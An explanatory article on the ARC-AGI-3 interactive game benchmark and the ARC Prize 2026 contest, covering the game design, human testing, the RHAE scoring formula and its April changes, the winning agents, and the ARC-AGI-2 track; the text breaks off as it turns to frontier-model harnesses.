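# ARC Prize 2026 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3 benchmark

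## What is ARC-AGI-3, and what did ARC Prize 2026 offer for solving it?

ARC-AGI-3 is an AI benchmark made up of small turn-based games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), a non-profit that builds such tests and runs contests around them, released it on 25 March 2026. An AI agent, a program that repeatedly observes a situation and acts, has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it finishes and how many moves it needs, compared with people who were also new to the game.

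On the same day, the foundation opened ARC Prize 2026, a contest for open-source solutions with about $2 million in prizes. It announced the results on 4 December 2026. Contest entries ran offline on limited hardware. The foundation separately tested frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the day, which are usually accessed over the internet. These models could not win prizes, and their scores are not directly comparable with contest scores because the contest entries played different games under different conditions.

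### From puzzles to games

The benchmark grew out of an argument by François Chollet, the AI researcher who co-founded the foundation with Mike Knoop. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed judging a system's intelligence by how efficiently it learns new skills rather than by how well it performs any one task. If a Go program beats every human player after an enormous amount of practice, that is still poor evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar game. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

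Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019 and used static puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, usually three, and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then has two attempts to apply that rule to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule. Grids are at most 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format but longer chains of reasoning. People need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

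One of the foundation's two reasons for leaving this format was contamination. A company can have a model write millions of ARC-style puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, until little in the hidden test puzzles is new to the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper states the foundation's belief that something like this had happened, by accident or on purpose. It cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the correct ARC numbering of colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. This is good evidence that the training material included ARC data, but it does not show how much that data contributed to the model's score.

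The other reason is that a static puzzle gives the solver everything it needs at the start, so it cannot test whether a system knows how to look for information or can decide what to aim for. Games can test both, and they also provide a move count, which puzzles lack. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) treats that count as a measure of how well a player converts information into a working strategy.

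Researchers had long tested AI on games, most famously on old Atari titles. On its *ARC-AGI-3* web page, ARC Prize objects that those systems memorised particular games, that nobody counted how much practice they needed, and that there was no truly hidden set of games to test them on. ARC-AGI-3 is meant to fix all three problems. It counts only actions, meaning moves in the game, and not time, computing power, data or risk. This makes it easier to compare people with machines, but the choice is debatable because an agent can use a great deal of computing power before every move without losing a point.

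### One game, move by move

Every game, which the foundation calls an "environment", appears on a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours. A program receives the grid as numbers from 0 to 15. Nothing moves between turns, so reflexes don't matter. After each action, the game returns a new picture, or a short series of pictures if something slides across the screen.

ARC Prize's *Actions* lists the controls as four direction keys, a fifth key whose function varies from game to game (rotate, pick up, fire), a click on any cell, an undo and a reset. Most games use only some of these, and each new picture comes with a list of the ones available. When clicking is available, the list doesn't show which of the 4,096 cells will respond.

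One of the public games is ls20. The foundation gives its games four-character codes because a proper name might reveal the goal. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*, described the game as it was in the July 2025 preview. The opening picture shows a dark grey maze, with no text to explain it or the objects on the screen. There is a row of small purple dots in the top left corner and three small red squares in the top right. A white and blue L-shape sits at the bottom left, a small black rectangle with a white and blue pattern near the top, and a blue and orange block further down.

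A newcomer's first game might then go like this (the order of events is an illustration, not a recorded playthrough).

The player presses "up" and compares the two pictures. One object has shifted, and after another move or two the row of purple dots is shorter. The player tries "left" and hits a wall. These moves bring the player no closer to winning, but they show how the game works. Exploration, the first of the four abilities that the *ARC-AGI-3* paper sets out to test, means acting to get information that nobody supplies.

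By now the player thinks that the keys move one particular object, walls stop it, and the purple dots are a kind of fuel. When the object passes over an odd-looking tile, a symbol elsewhere on the screen changes, so the player adds a rule that this tile alters that symbol. The paper calls this second ability modelling, which means turning raw observations into a "world model" of the game that predicts what the next action will do.

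The player still hasn't been told the goal, but notices a second symbol, of the same kind as the first but different in detail, and guesses that the two should match. This is goal-setting, the third ability, which means identifying a state of the game worth reaching without being told. The guess is right, as ARC Prize describes ls20 as carrying a matching symbol to another object after the symbol has gone through various transformations.

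The player then has to plan and follow a route that takes the object over the right tile, as many times as needed, and then to the target before the fuel runs out, changing the plan if something unexpected happens. The first level allows three lives, which the red squares probably represent. When the symbols match and the object reaches the target, the level ends and a harder one begins.

Over the whole game, the player has to match colour, shape and rotation, sometimes for more than one target. When planning a route, the player has to check that there is enough fuel to reach both the next stop and the one after it. Still, Sawtell-Rickson, who wrote partial solutions by hand, found that even the hardest level did not need a very complex planning algorithm. About 80% of the code went into recognising what was on the screen. ChatGPT also had trouble interpreting the screen. Shown a picture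 of ls20 in July 2025, it guessed sensibly that the purple dots might be a progress bar, but it mistook the red squares for the buttons of a computer window and picked the wrong object as the player. Shown a second picture after a single move, it invented some changes and missed others.

The progression in ls20 is typical of the games. The first level of each game serves as a tutorial and is easy enough to win sometimes by chance; random play wins the first level of ls20 one time in 355. For later levels, the designers' general limit for random play was one win in 10,000. Each game must contain several mechanics, and the difficulty should come from combining what the player has already learned rather than from enlarging the same maze.

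Other games look nothing like a maze. In ft09, the player reproduces patterns. In vc33, the player clicks to shift volume between containers until the fill levels line up. The game's first level takes fewer than five actions in the released version. StochasticGoose, the agent that won a small preview contest in 2025, began vc33 with nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned which parts of the screen responded. It eventually succeeded, but counting actions shows how much less efficient its search was than a person's few trial clicks.

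To keep the games fair to people and machines, the designers let them rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the notions that small children already have: objects persist, things fall and bounce, some shapes have holes, and some things pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers, pictures of keys and the convention that green means "go". To test for novelty, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than about half as long as two separate solutions combined.

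### Three sets of games

Reports disagree about the size of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the launch post, speaks of hundreds of environments and thousands of levels. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives six games of eight to ten levels each, which was correct for the 2025 preview and is now out of date. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper is the best authority, and it counts 135 games in three sets:

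- The public set has 25 games, open to everyone.
- The semi-private set has 55 hidden games, on which the foundation tests commercial models.
- The private set has another 55 hidden games, which rank the contest entries.

The paper requires at least six levels per game, though its worked scoring examples assume five. The public set has 183 levels, according to both *Schema* (2026), a research paper on an agent for these games, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Agents & Tool Use*. Given the six-level minimum, each hidden set must contain at least 330 levels.

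The foundation deliberately made the public games a poor guide to the hidden ones. The public games are easier and show only some of the mechanics. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one so that people could train on them. In ARC-AGI-3, the hidden games far outnumber the public ones, which serve mainly as a demonstration. To show that a high public score can be misleading, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. The foundation never puts public scores on its official leaderboard.

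The foundation can protect the private set of hidden games better than the semi-private set, because it doesn't send the private games to other companies' servers. Testing a commercial model requires sending the semi-private games to those servers, which creates a small risk that the games leak into later training.

### The contest and its prizes

ARC Prize divided the 2026 contest into three tracks: one for agents that play ARC-AGI-3, one for programs that solve the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and one for research papers. All three tracks started on 25 March. The ARC-AGI-3 track had interim deadlines on 30 June and 30 September. Final submissions were due on 2 November and papers on 8 November, and the results came on 4 December.

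| Track | Prize | Amount | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Grand Prize | $700,000 | First eligible agent to score 100% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Top scores | $75,000 | Five places: $40,000, $15,000, $10,000, $5,000 and $5,000 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Milestones | $75,000 | At each interim deadline, $25,000, $10,000 and $2,500 for the best open-source agents |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Progress prizes | $275,000 | Eight places, from $75,000 down to $15,000 |
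| ARC-AGI-2 | Grand Prize | $275,000 | Best written account of a solution |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Bonus | $150,000 | A score of at least 85% |
| Papers | Paper prizes | about $450,000 | Papers that advance understanding of how to do well on ARC-AGI |

The figure for papers is what remains of the $2 million after the other two tracks, which come to $850,000 and $700,000.

The terms for ARC-AGI-2 changed after the launch. In March, the foundation guaranteed that track's Grand Prize to the best open-source solution, because this was to be the format's last year and nobody had reached the 85% that earlier contests required. Under the later rules, in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the Grand Prize goes to the best write-up instead. Judges score each write-up from 0 to 5 on six criteria and average the scores. The separate bonus goes to the first eligible solution to reach 85%. Four teams passed 85%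 and shared the money, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

The milestone prizes were new in 2026. ARC Prize intended them to reward new ideas during the contest and to encourage people to develop those ideas further. Milestone winners had to publish their code, so everyone else could study the leading agents months before the contest ended.

### What an entry had to look like

Entrants submit through Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. They upload a notebook, a file of runnable code, whose main part is a function that takes the latest picture of the game and returns the next action. According to ARC Prize's guide for entrants, Kaggle first runs the notebook to check that it works. When the entrant then submits it to the competition, Kaggle runs it again on the hidden games and posts a score. Kaggle limits daily submissions, so entrants do most of their testing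 on their own computers with the public games.

The notebook has no internet connection during evaluation, so an entry cannot call GPT, Claude or other commercial models that run on their makers' servers. The agent must rely on what is in the notebook when it starts, either ordinary code or a model whose weights anyone can download. The restriction also helps keep the private games secret, since an agent cannot send them out.

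Hardware also limited what entrants could run. They could choose a machine with no graphics processor, one with two Nvidia T4 cards, one with a P100, or one with an RTX 6000, the strongest option, which Kaggle reserved for the ARC-AGI-3 track. ARC Prize published a sample agent that uses GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable large language model from OpenAI, but warned that it runs slowly even on the RTX card and advised consulting the model only when reasoning is needed. The sample suggests about 50 actions per game and shows the model only the last two steps, because each picture is a grid of thousands of numbers and a few of them fill the model's working memory. An agent that spends too long on its games produces no scorecard before the time cutoff, and the whole run fails.

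Because of these limits, contest scores and frontier-model scores measure different things. A contest agent runs on one rented machine with a time limit, while testing a company's model on the semi-private games can cost thousands of dollars in computing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of one such test at $26,000.

ARC Prize required entrants to publish their solutions before receiving official scores on the private evaluation. Entrants had to release their own code under a licence that lets anyone use it freely, such as CC0 or MIT-0, and any third-party code they used needed a licence that at least permits public sharing. These rules give other researchers working programs that they can run and study.

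ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* lists $850,000 in prizes for the ARC-AGI-3 track, but only the $150,000 for top scores and milestones was guaranteed. The other $700,000 was a Grand Prize for scoring 100%, which meant finishing every level of every private game with about as few actions as the human baseline, the number human testers needed. An almost perfect entry would earn only the $40,000 first prize. The best entry scored 72.56%, Faisal reported, so nobody won the Grand Prize. Under the rules, it stays on offer in the next annual contest.

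## How were people tested, and how is an agent scored against them?

The human baseline comes from tests that ARC Prize ran in San Francisco on people who had never seen the games. For the 2025 preview, ARC Prize had only the records of people who played on its website, and it conceded that some of them might have played anonymously before logging in. Someone who already knows a game needs fewer actions, which would make the baseline unfairly hard to match. For the full release, ARC Prize therefore tested people in person and let them play each game only once.

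### The human tests

According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, released with the data in April 2026, gives 458 participants. The participants were members of the public with a range of ages, incomes, education and jobs, and the foundation did not select them for skill at puzzles. But they all had to come to a testing centre in one city, so they were not a random sample of the world's population.

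A session lasted 90 minutes. ARC Prize paid each participant $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game completed. People tried about nine games per session, so ARC Prize later put the cost at about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Participants could spend about 20 minutes on a game and had to stop after 30. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes and the median failed one 5.9, so many of those who failed probably moved on to another game rather than running out of time. ARC Prize discarded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games looking for easy ones.

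Participants did not know that the test was connected to ARC Prize or AI. They learned which controls a game used. The foundation says they also received the same prompt as the models, which begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

About ten people tried each game. For the 25 public games, ARC Prize released step-by-step records of 342 plays, of which 145 (42%) reached the end of the game. All ten testers finished r11l, six of 13 finished ls20, and two of 14 finished bp35. Four people reached the last of bp35's nine levels but got stuck there, while three of the ten people who tried ka59 never got past the first level.

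### What "humans solve 100%" means

In its launch post, ARC Prize (2026) wrote, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% means that for each game, at least two people, playing independently, finished all the levels on their first attempt, not that a typical person would score 100%. ARC Prize included only games that met this condition, and developers reworked candidates that didn't, so the human score was guaranteed to be 100%.

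The 0.26% score, by contrast, also depends on the number of actions. The Decoder warned in an early news report, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, that people and machines were not measured on the same scale.

The human figure supports a narrower claim, that people can solve every game without special training. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence for the public games. It reports 144 completed runs, covering all 25 public games, by 64 people who were recruited online, paid, and asked to think aloud. Players first had to pass a practice game, then had up to an hour per game. The analysis kept only completed runs, so it gives no second estimate of how often people fail. The failure rate may well be higher for the hidden games than in the public records, because the foundation made the hidden games harder.

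### The score, step by step

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE (pronounced "ray"). For each completed level, the launch version divided the human baseline by the agent's number of actions, capped the result at 1 and squared it. If $h_l$ is the baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ the agent's action count, the level score was

$$S_l = \min\left(1, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

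At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-lowest action count among people playing it for the first time. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 is half as efficient as the human baseline and scores 25%. An agent that takes 200 scores 1%, and one that never finishes the level scores zero.

Each level has its own baseline because levels differ in length. The sixth level of vc33 takes about ten times as many actions as the first, so a single total for the game would mostly reflect the long levels.

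The game score is a weighted average of the level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, because an agent can sometimes win the early levels by luck. The final score is the plain average over all games. ARC Prize (2026) added both the squaring and the weights to its software on 9 March, about two weeks before the launch.

Suppose an agent finishes five levels of a six-level game. The action counts here are invented, and the last column applies the rules in force since April.

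| Level | Second-best person | Median person | Agent | Score at launch | Score since April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 25% | 56.25% |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 200 | 1% | 4% |
| 3 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100% | 115% |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 64% | 100% |
| 5 | 50 | 60 | 100 | 25% | 36% |
| 6 | 60 | 75 | not finished | 0% | 0% |

The weights add up to 21, so the game score at launch would have been

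$$\frac{1(25) + 2(1) + 3(100) + 4(64) + 5(25) + 6(0)}{21} = \frac{708}{21} \approx 33.7\%$$

That score is low for an agent that completed five of the six levels, partly because the ratios are squared. Without squaring, it would have scored 44.8%.

momom2, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected that the formula punishes anything below human efficiency quadratically for no good reason, which makes it close to a pass-or-fail test. ARC Prize's reason is that plain ratios give half marks for taking twice as many actions as a person, which it considers too generous to separate nearly human play from wasteful play. It wanted to devalue brute force in particular.

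The squaring can still give a lower score to an agent that has worked out more of the game. An agent that finishes all six levels with five times the baseline number of actions scores 4%, while one that matches the baseline on the easy first level and then gets stuck scores 1/21, or 4.8%. A low RHAE score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of completed levels.

Squaring lowered the models' scores at launch, but even the best model failed nearly every level. To save money, ARC Prize stops a frontier model once it has used five times the baseline on a level, so any level it finishes earns at least 4%. The best score at launch was 0.37%, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the same cutoff applied then, Gemini finished at most about 9% of the levels, counted by weight (25 times 0.37%).

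### The changes of April 2026

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists two changes to the score on 14 April.

ARC Prize changed the baseline from the second-best player to the median player after finding at least one level where players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong guess ruled out the shortest solution. When the baseline is one of the fastest runs, a player can lose much of the score through one such guess.

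The foundation also raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, a player who easily beat the baseline on five of six levels but was a little slow on the other would score below 100% for the game. For example, if the slow level is the third and takes 25% more actions than the baseline, it earns 64%, and the old game score would be 94.9%. Under the new cap, the extra credit from the fast levels raises the game score to 100%.

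To stop fast play from making up for unfinished levels, ARC Prize added a maximum for each game. For an agent that completes the first $k$ of $n$ levels, the current formulas are

$$S_l = \min\{(h_l/a_l)^2,\ 1.15\}, \qquad E = \frac{\min\{1+2+\dots+k,\ \ 1S_1+2S_2+\dots+kS_k\}}{1+2+\dots+n}$$

An agent that completes all but the last of six levels can thus never score more than 15/21, or 71.4%, for the game. The agent in the table rises from 33.7% to 47.1%. (The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132% on a level. The paper's explanation and the foundation's scoring rules both give 115%, which an agent reaches by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.)

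ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the official baseline as the "upper median" of the people who completed the level, which is third place if four or five people did, although one passage of the revised paper still calls the second-best player the baseline. The foundation's September analysis of GPT-6 Astra uses the median of the same group.

A level's baseline includes only the people who finished it, so on hard levels the "median player" is much better than the median tester. Only three of the 13 people who tried su15 completed its fifth level, and the same three finished the game. When two or three people finish a level, the upper median is the second-best player, so the April change made no difference to the baseline on the last five of su15's nine levels, which carry the most weight.

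ARC Prize said the two changes together raised both human and AI scores by about 0.5 percentage points. Its announcement gave no recalculated scores for individual models. An increase of that size would more than double Gemini's 0.37% but leave it under 1%. The foundation also released new versions of 15 public games the same day, 14 April, so public scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

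momom2 complained that the paper did not give testers' average score under these rules, and estimated it from the paper's graphs, with help from the AI model Claude, at between 40% and 80%. The released records allow a rough check. Exactly ten people played each of five public games (ar25, ft09, ka59, r11l and vc33). Even if all of them had matched the baseline on every level they finished, their average score would have been about 67%, and slower play would lower it. The sample is small and these games are among the easier ones, but the top of momom2's range looks too high. An AI system that scores 100% does considerably better than the average person who came to the testing centre.

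### Pictures, numbers and free thinking

ARC Prize maintains that people and models received identical information. However, people looked at a coloured screen, while models in the official tests received the grid as numbers.

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 both as numbers and as an image. With numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions, kept running into walls and never finished. With an image, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, against a human baseline of about 10. This was one trial on one level, so the exact figures mean little, but the gap is very large. *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a harness that lets models inspect images of the game, reports a much smaller effect across all 25 public games. Scores were comparable with images and number grids, though with images the models took fewer actions and processed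 much less text. The form of the input probably matters less when the model or its harness is good at interpreting the grid.

ARC Prize argues that perception did not limit the models' performance. On a variant of the game tr87, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, with the game data in the same numerical format both times. This shows that the data contain everything a player needs. But the harness also let Claude run code on past grids, so the result does not show that Claude could read the data without help.

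The other difference is that thinking time between actions isn't counted. ARC Prize counts only actions partly because this makes it easier to compare people with machines. It also does so because blind trial and error uses up actions, and because actions outside a game can be dangerous or impossible to undo. The action count is meant to show how much experience of the game the player needed, whereas the cost of computing shows how much work a solution took.

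The score measures more than learning, because part of the gap between people and machines comes from how efficiently they carry out a plan once they know the rules. Liu and colleagues found that after people understood all of a level's main mechanisms, they took another 95 actions on average to finish it, compared with 49 for AI agents with harnesses.

People also had good reasons not to plan every action. They had no code interpreter or scratch pad, they were timed, and they earned $5 for finishing a game but nothing extra for using fewer actions. Banwait points out that the scoring instead favours an agent that analyses and plans as much as it can before acting in the game.

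## Who won ARC Prize 2026, and how do the winning systems work?

Tufa Labs, Benjamin Crouzier's AI research lab, won the small preview contest in 2025, the first milestone prize in June 2026 and the overall ARC-AGI-3 track in December. Its preview agent did almost no planning and tried thousands of actions. By June the team had switched to a language model that plays by writing code. This approach suits the benchmark's scoring, which counts actions but not thinking.

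### The 2025 preview contest

ARC Prize opened the preview on 17 July 2025 to try out its game format before building the full benchmark. Developers had 30 days and three public games to work with, and three hidden games decided the result. Twelve entries came in, and ARC Prize tested eight of them on the hidden games. Four of the agents show the range of methods:

| Agent | How it chose actions | Levels finished | Actions used | Score |
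|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose (Tufa Labs) | A neural network predicted which actions would change the picture | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | A map of situations already seen, plus rules | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | A map of pictures already seen | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | A language model with a small purpose-built programming language | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

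Blind Squirrel took second place although Fluxonian had a higher score. ARC Prize's list is sorted by the number of levels finished, which probably decided the places.

Dries Smit, who built StochasticGoose in two weeks, explained the design in a podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026). Three games were too few to train an agent on in advance, because it would only have memorised them. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to repeat whatever earned a reward, was also unsuitable, because the only reward is for finishing a level and an agent never returns to a level it has finished. Smit first tried to have the agent build a world model and seek out situations that the model predicted badly. This didn't work in time, so he used a cruder assumption, that any action that changes the picture is worth exploring. The network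 learned during play which of the roughly 4,000 possible actions changed the picture, and the agent concentrated on those.

Blind Squirrel searched more systematically. It built a map of which action led from one picture to the next and cut off branches that looped back or changed nothing. Whenever it made progress, it worked backwards through the map, labelled the earlier pictures by their distance from the success, and retrained a small network to prefer actions that led towards the next success.

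ARC Prize concluded that random search had worked too well on some of the preview games, and it made the full release harder to search. According to Smit, the timer bar in the new games moves even when an action does nothing useful, so the agent can no longer learn much from a change in the picture. The new score also penalizes wasted actions far more, because it squares the ratio between human and agent action counts, which the preview score did not. StochasticGoose used about 14,000 actions for each level it finished.

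Some contestants still used search in 2026. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes an entry in which a small network, trained beforehand on the public games, ranks the actions of a search program and keeps learning after every move. In tests limited to 380 actions, on games it had not trained on, the agent finished the first level in 40% of runs, compared with 13% for the search program alone. The entry scored only 0.20% on Kaggle's hidden games. Even a perfect first level is worth less than 5% of a six-level game, and search usually needs many actions to finish it.

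### The Duck and the first milestone

Tufa Labs won the June milestone with an agent called The Duck, which scored 1.21%, according to Banwait. An agent called Reki came second with 0.87%, and Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad's "forge" came third. If each game had six levels, an agent would earn about 1.2%, roughly The Duck's score, by finishing only the first level of a quarter of the games at human efficiency.

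The Duck runs Qwen 3.6 27B, a downloadable model with 27 billion parameters, which is small enough for the contest's single graphics card. Smit said that the team took the idea from two agents, Arcgentica and RGB Agent, that had done well with Anthropic's much larger Opus models. ARC Prize describes a loop that treats each game as a programming problem:

1. The harness puts the current state of the game into Python variables.
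2. The model looks at the board. It can use an image, a grid of text characters, or a tool that picks out one region for a closer look, and it chooses whichever is most useful at that point.
3. The model reasons in words about what it sees, then writes some Python, which may call ready-made helper functions.
4. The harness runs the code, and the model takes an action in the game.
5. The model examines the result and starts again.

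Writing code lets the model do more computing at the points in the game that need it. Smit pointed out that an agent that predicts one action at a time does the same amount of computing for every move, whereas a person in a maze works out the route at the start and then walks it. The Duck can also work out a route once and send the moves as a batch. It can write its world model as a Python program and run a standard search algorithm on it, which might try thousands of routes without using a single action in the real game. The language model also has knowledge that StochasticGoose lacked, and even a small language model can recognise a maze.

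A long game produces more text than the model can take in at once, so the Duck discards the oldest messages and keeps only its basic instructions and the recent history. Tufa Labs deliberately kept the rest of the harness simple. It found that hand-made tools made the agent worse, and it credited its progress to using images and better underlying models.

The Duck's weak point was identifying the goal. Team members told Machine Learning Street Talk that their agents often took the goal to be running the energy bar down or stepping on some area ten times. In ls20, an agent would match the symbols correctly but stop one move short of the exit, expecting to have won. It would not make the last move because it treated the exit square as outside the maze, whereas a person would just try the move.

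Reki and forge both grew out of ARC Prize's sample agent and use Gemma-4-31B, a downloadable Google model that can read images. Neither system writes code. On each turn, Reki shows the model recent pictures of the game and asks for a short structured reply covering what has changed, the plan and the next one to four actions. About every ten steps, Reki updates a set of notes. Separate hand-written rules steer exploratory clicks towards small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons, and stop the agent from clicking on a type of object that never responds.

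Murad's forge works in much the same way, but it can also generate several candidate actions and have another component choose between them. Its best run had both features switched off. Together with Tufa Labs' experience, this suggests that in June the models limited the scores more than the software around them did.

### From 1% to 72%

Tufa Labs came first in the final ranking with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came second. The $700,000 Grand Prize went unclaimed. In a news report on the final results, Faisal does not name the winners of the second milestone, which closed on 30 September.

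The winning score is about 60 times what The Duck scored in June. The two scores may come from different sets of games, because each entry plays 110 hidden games and the leaderboard during the contest used only half of them, but that could hardly explain such a large increase. Unfinished levels cap the score, so Tufa Labs' final agent must have finished hidden levels worth at least 72.56% of the total weight, including many of the late and difficult ones.

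How it did so is much less clear. Faisal credits the year's results in general to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test, but does not describe either of the top two agents. All the winning solutions are open source, however.

A better model probably explains part of the improvement. Banwait reran The Duck on the contest hardware with a newer open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and it finished 129 of the 183 public levels, counting any level solved in at least one of four parallel attempts. Banwait's own entry, Sarbloh, finished 143 in a single attempt with the same model. But Sarbloh's best score on the hidden games was 16.53%, so a newer model alone is unlikely to have raised The Duck's score to 72.56%.

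Sarbloh's results also show that the public games predict contest scores poorly. Sarbloh scored about 60% on them, but the hidden games are harder and it had less time for each. It had over eight hours for the 25 public games, or about 20 minutes of machine time each, and nine hours for the 110 contest games, or about five minutes each.

Like The Duck, Sarbloh uses a language model that acts through Python. Banwait lists the best hidden score after each group of changes (the groups don't strictly follow the order of submission):

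| Change to Sarbloh | Best hidden score |
|---|---|
| First version, adapted from the public harness Prime Agent | 0.27% |
| Faster software for running the model | 5.14% |
| One command for planning and sending up to 100 moves | 5.65% |
| A fixed rule for dropping old messages | 6.06% |
| Lasting notes on goals, plans, hypotheses and findings | 10.98% |
| A program that describes the board, plus further memory changes | 16.53% |

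Speed and memory account for much of the rise. A faster model can do more reasoning before time runs out, and lasting notes preserve discoveries after the messages that recorded them are gone.

Banwait puts more weight on the last change and argues that agents fail mainly because they misread the board. Sarbloh's board program identifies the objects in each picture and calculates relations between them, such as whether the player can reach a box and in how many steps. It presents these as facts. It also guesses what each object is for and attaches a one-action test to each guess. In ls20, for example, it guessed which block was the player and suggested pressing an arrow key to see whether the block moved. The tests are necessary because the guesses are often wrong, and the program correctly identified the player in only six of 14 keyboard games that Banwait had not used to develop it.

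The evidence that perception is the main obstacle is weaker than the paper suggests. The last change added the board program but also altered the agent's memory, so the 5.55-point gain can't be attributed to the program alone. On the public games, Sarbloh scored 59.4% in a full run without the program and 63.5% in one with it, a modest difference if perception is the main obstacle.

In the run without the program, most of the points Sarbloh lost came from levels it never finished, rather than from wasted moves on levels it did. It restated its goal a median of eight times on levels where it got stuck, versus once on levels it finished. In vc33 it wrote that the game was unsolvable after 739 actions, then took another 1,240. Banwait attributes these failures to perception too, but they look just as much like The Duck's difficulty guessing the goal.

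### The ARC-AGI-2 track

Chen won the track for the older, static puzzles with 91.25%. The 2025 winning team, NVARC, scored 24.03%. Tufa Labs came second, and four teams passed 85%.

In this track, a program has up to 12 hours on four small Nvidia L4 graphics cards to solve 240 hidden puzzles. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes how NVARC used that budget in 2025. The team trained a language model with at most four billion parameters on millions of puzzle examples, many of them synthetic, until it could write out answer grids directly. During the contest, the program briefly trained the model again on each new puzzle's examples. It then searched for likely answers and favoured those to which the model still assigned a high probability when the puzzle was rotated or mirrored.

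Nguyen and Trinh entered the 2026 contest themselves, and their 189 scored runs show how much difference newer open models made. Their improved version of NVARC's model averaged 33.06% on the semi-private puzzles, and nearly 96,000 carefully built synthetic puzzles did not raise that score. They then tried Qwen3.8-27B, a general reasoning model that works through tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) before it answers. They raised its score from 26.81% to 44.03%, mostly by managing its time better. They capped the length of its reasoning and gave every puzzle one long attempt before any puzzle got a second. After each answer, the model also wrote a Python program for the puzzle's rule, and the solver checked that program against the puzzle's examples.

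Their best result, 56.67%, came from Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that Sarbloh also used. It was too big to run efficiently on the four cards. Each layer has 512 "experts", sub-networks of which only a few process any one token. Nguyen and Trinh deleted 216 experts per layer, which freed memory for the model to work on more puzzles at once.

Chen's score is almost 35 points higher still, though on a different set of hidden puzzles. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes Chen's method. A small model also improved on 2025's results. Faisal mentions that it had just 76 million parameters, was trained from scratch, and reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

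EconoTimes reports that Chen also received the $275,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-2, the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize ever awarded, and links it to the 91.25% score. Faisal's estimate of Chen's total winnings, roughly $450,000, supports that report. First place in this track, second place in the ARC-AGI-3 track and a quarter of the bonus for passing 85% would come to $127,500, and the Grand Prize would raise that to $402,500. The remainder presumably came from the paper prizes.

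### Papers, participation and money

Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the paper track with a method that lets a model use code to search the complete record of its own game.

ARC Prize 2026 was much bigger than the previous year's contest. Chollet and colleagues counted 1,455 teams, 15,154 entries and 90 papers in 2025. For 2026, Faisal gives 8,466 teams, 98,208 entries and 708 papers. Part of the growth in teams and entries comes from the format, since there were two Kaggle competitions instead of one and a team that entered both may be counted twice. The number of papers, which this doesn't affect, grew almost eightfold.

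ARC Prize paid out nearly $1 million, about half of what it had offered. The unclaimed ARC-AGI-3 Grand Prize accounts for $700,000 of the difference. ARC Prize apparently also held back the remaining amount, roughly $300,000; its rules allow it to make fewer awards than planned.

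## How did frontier models get from under 1% to 100%, and why does the setup change the score?

Frontier models' scores on the 55 semi-private games rose during 2026 partly because the models improved and partly because the harness changed. The harness is the software that shows a model the game and carries out its moves. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter, which ARC Prize added in September, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, which automatically shortens a long conversation so the model can continue.

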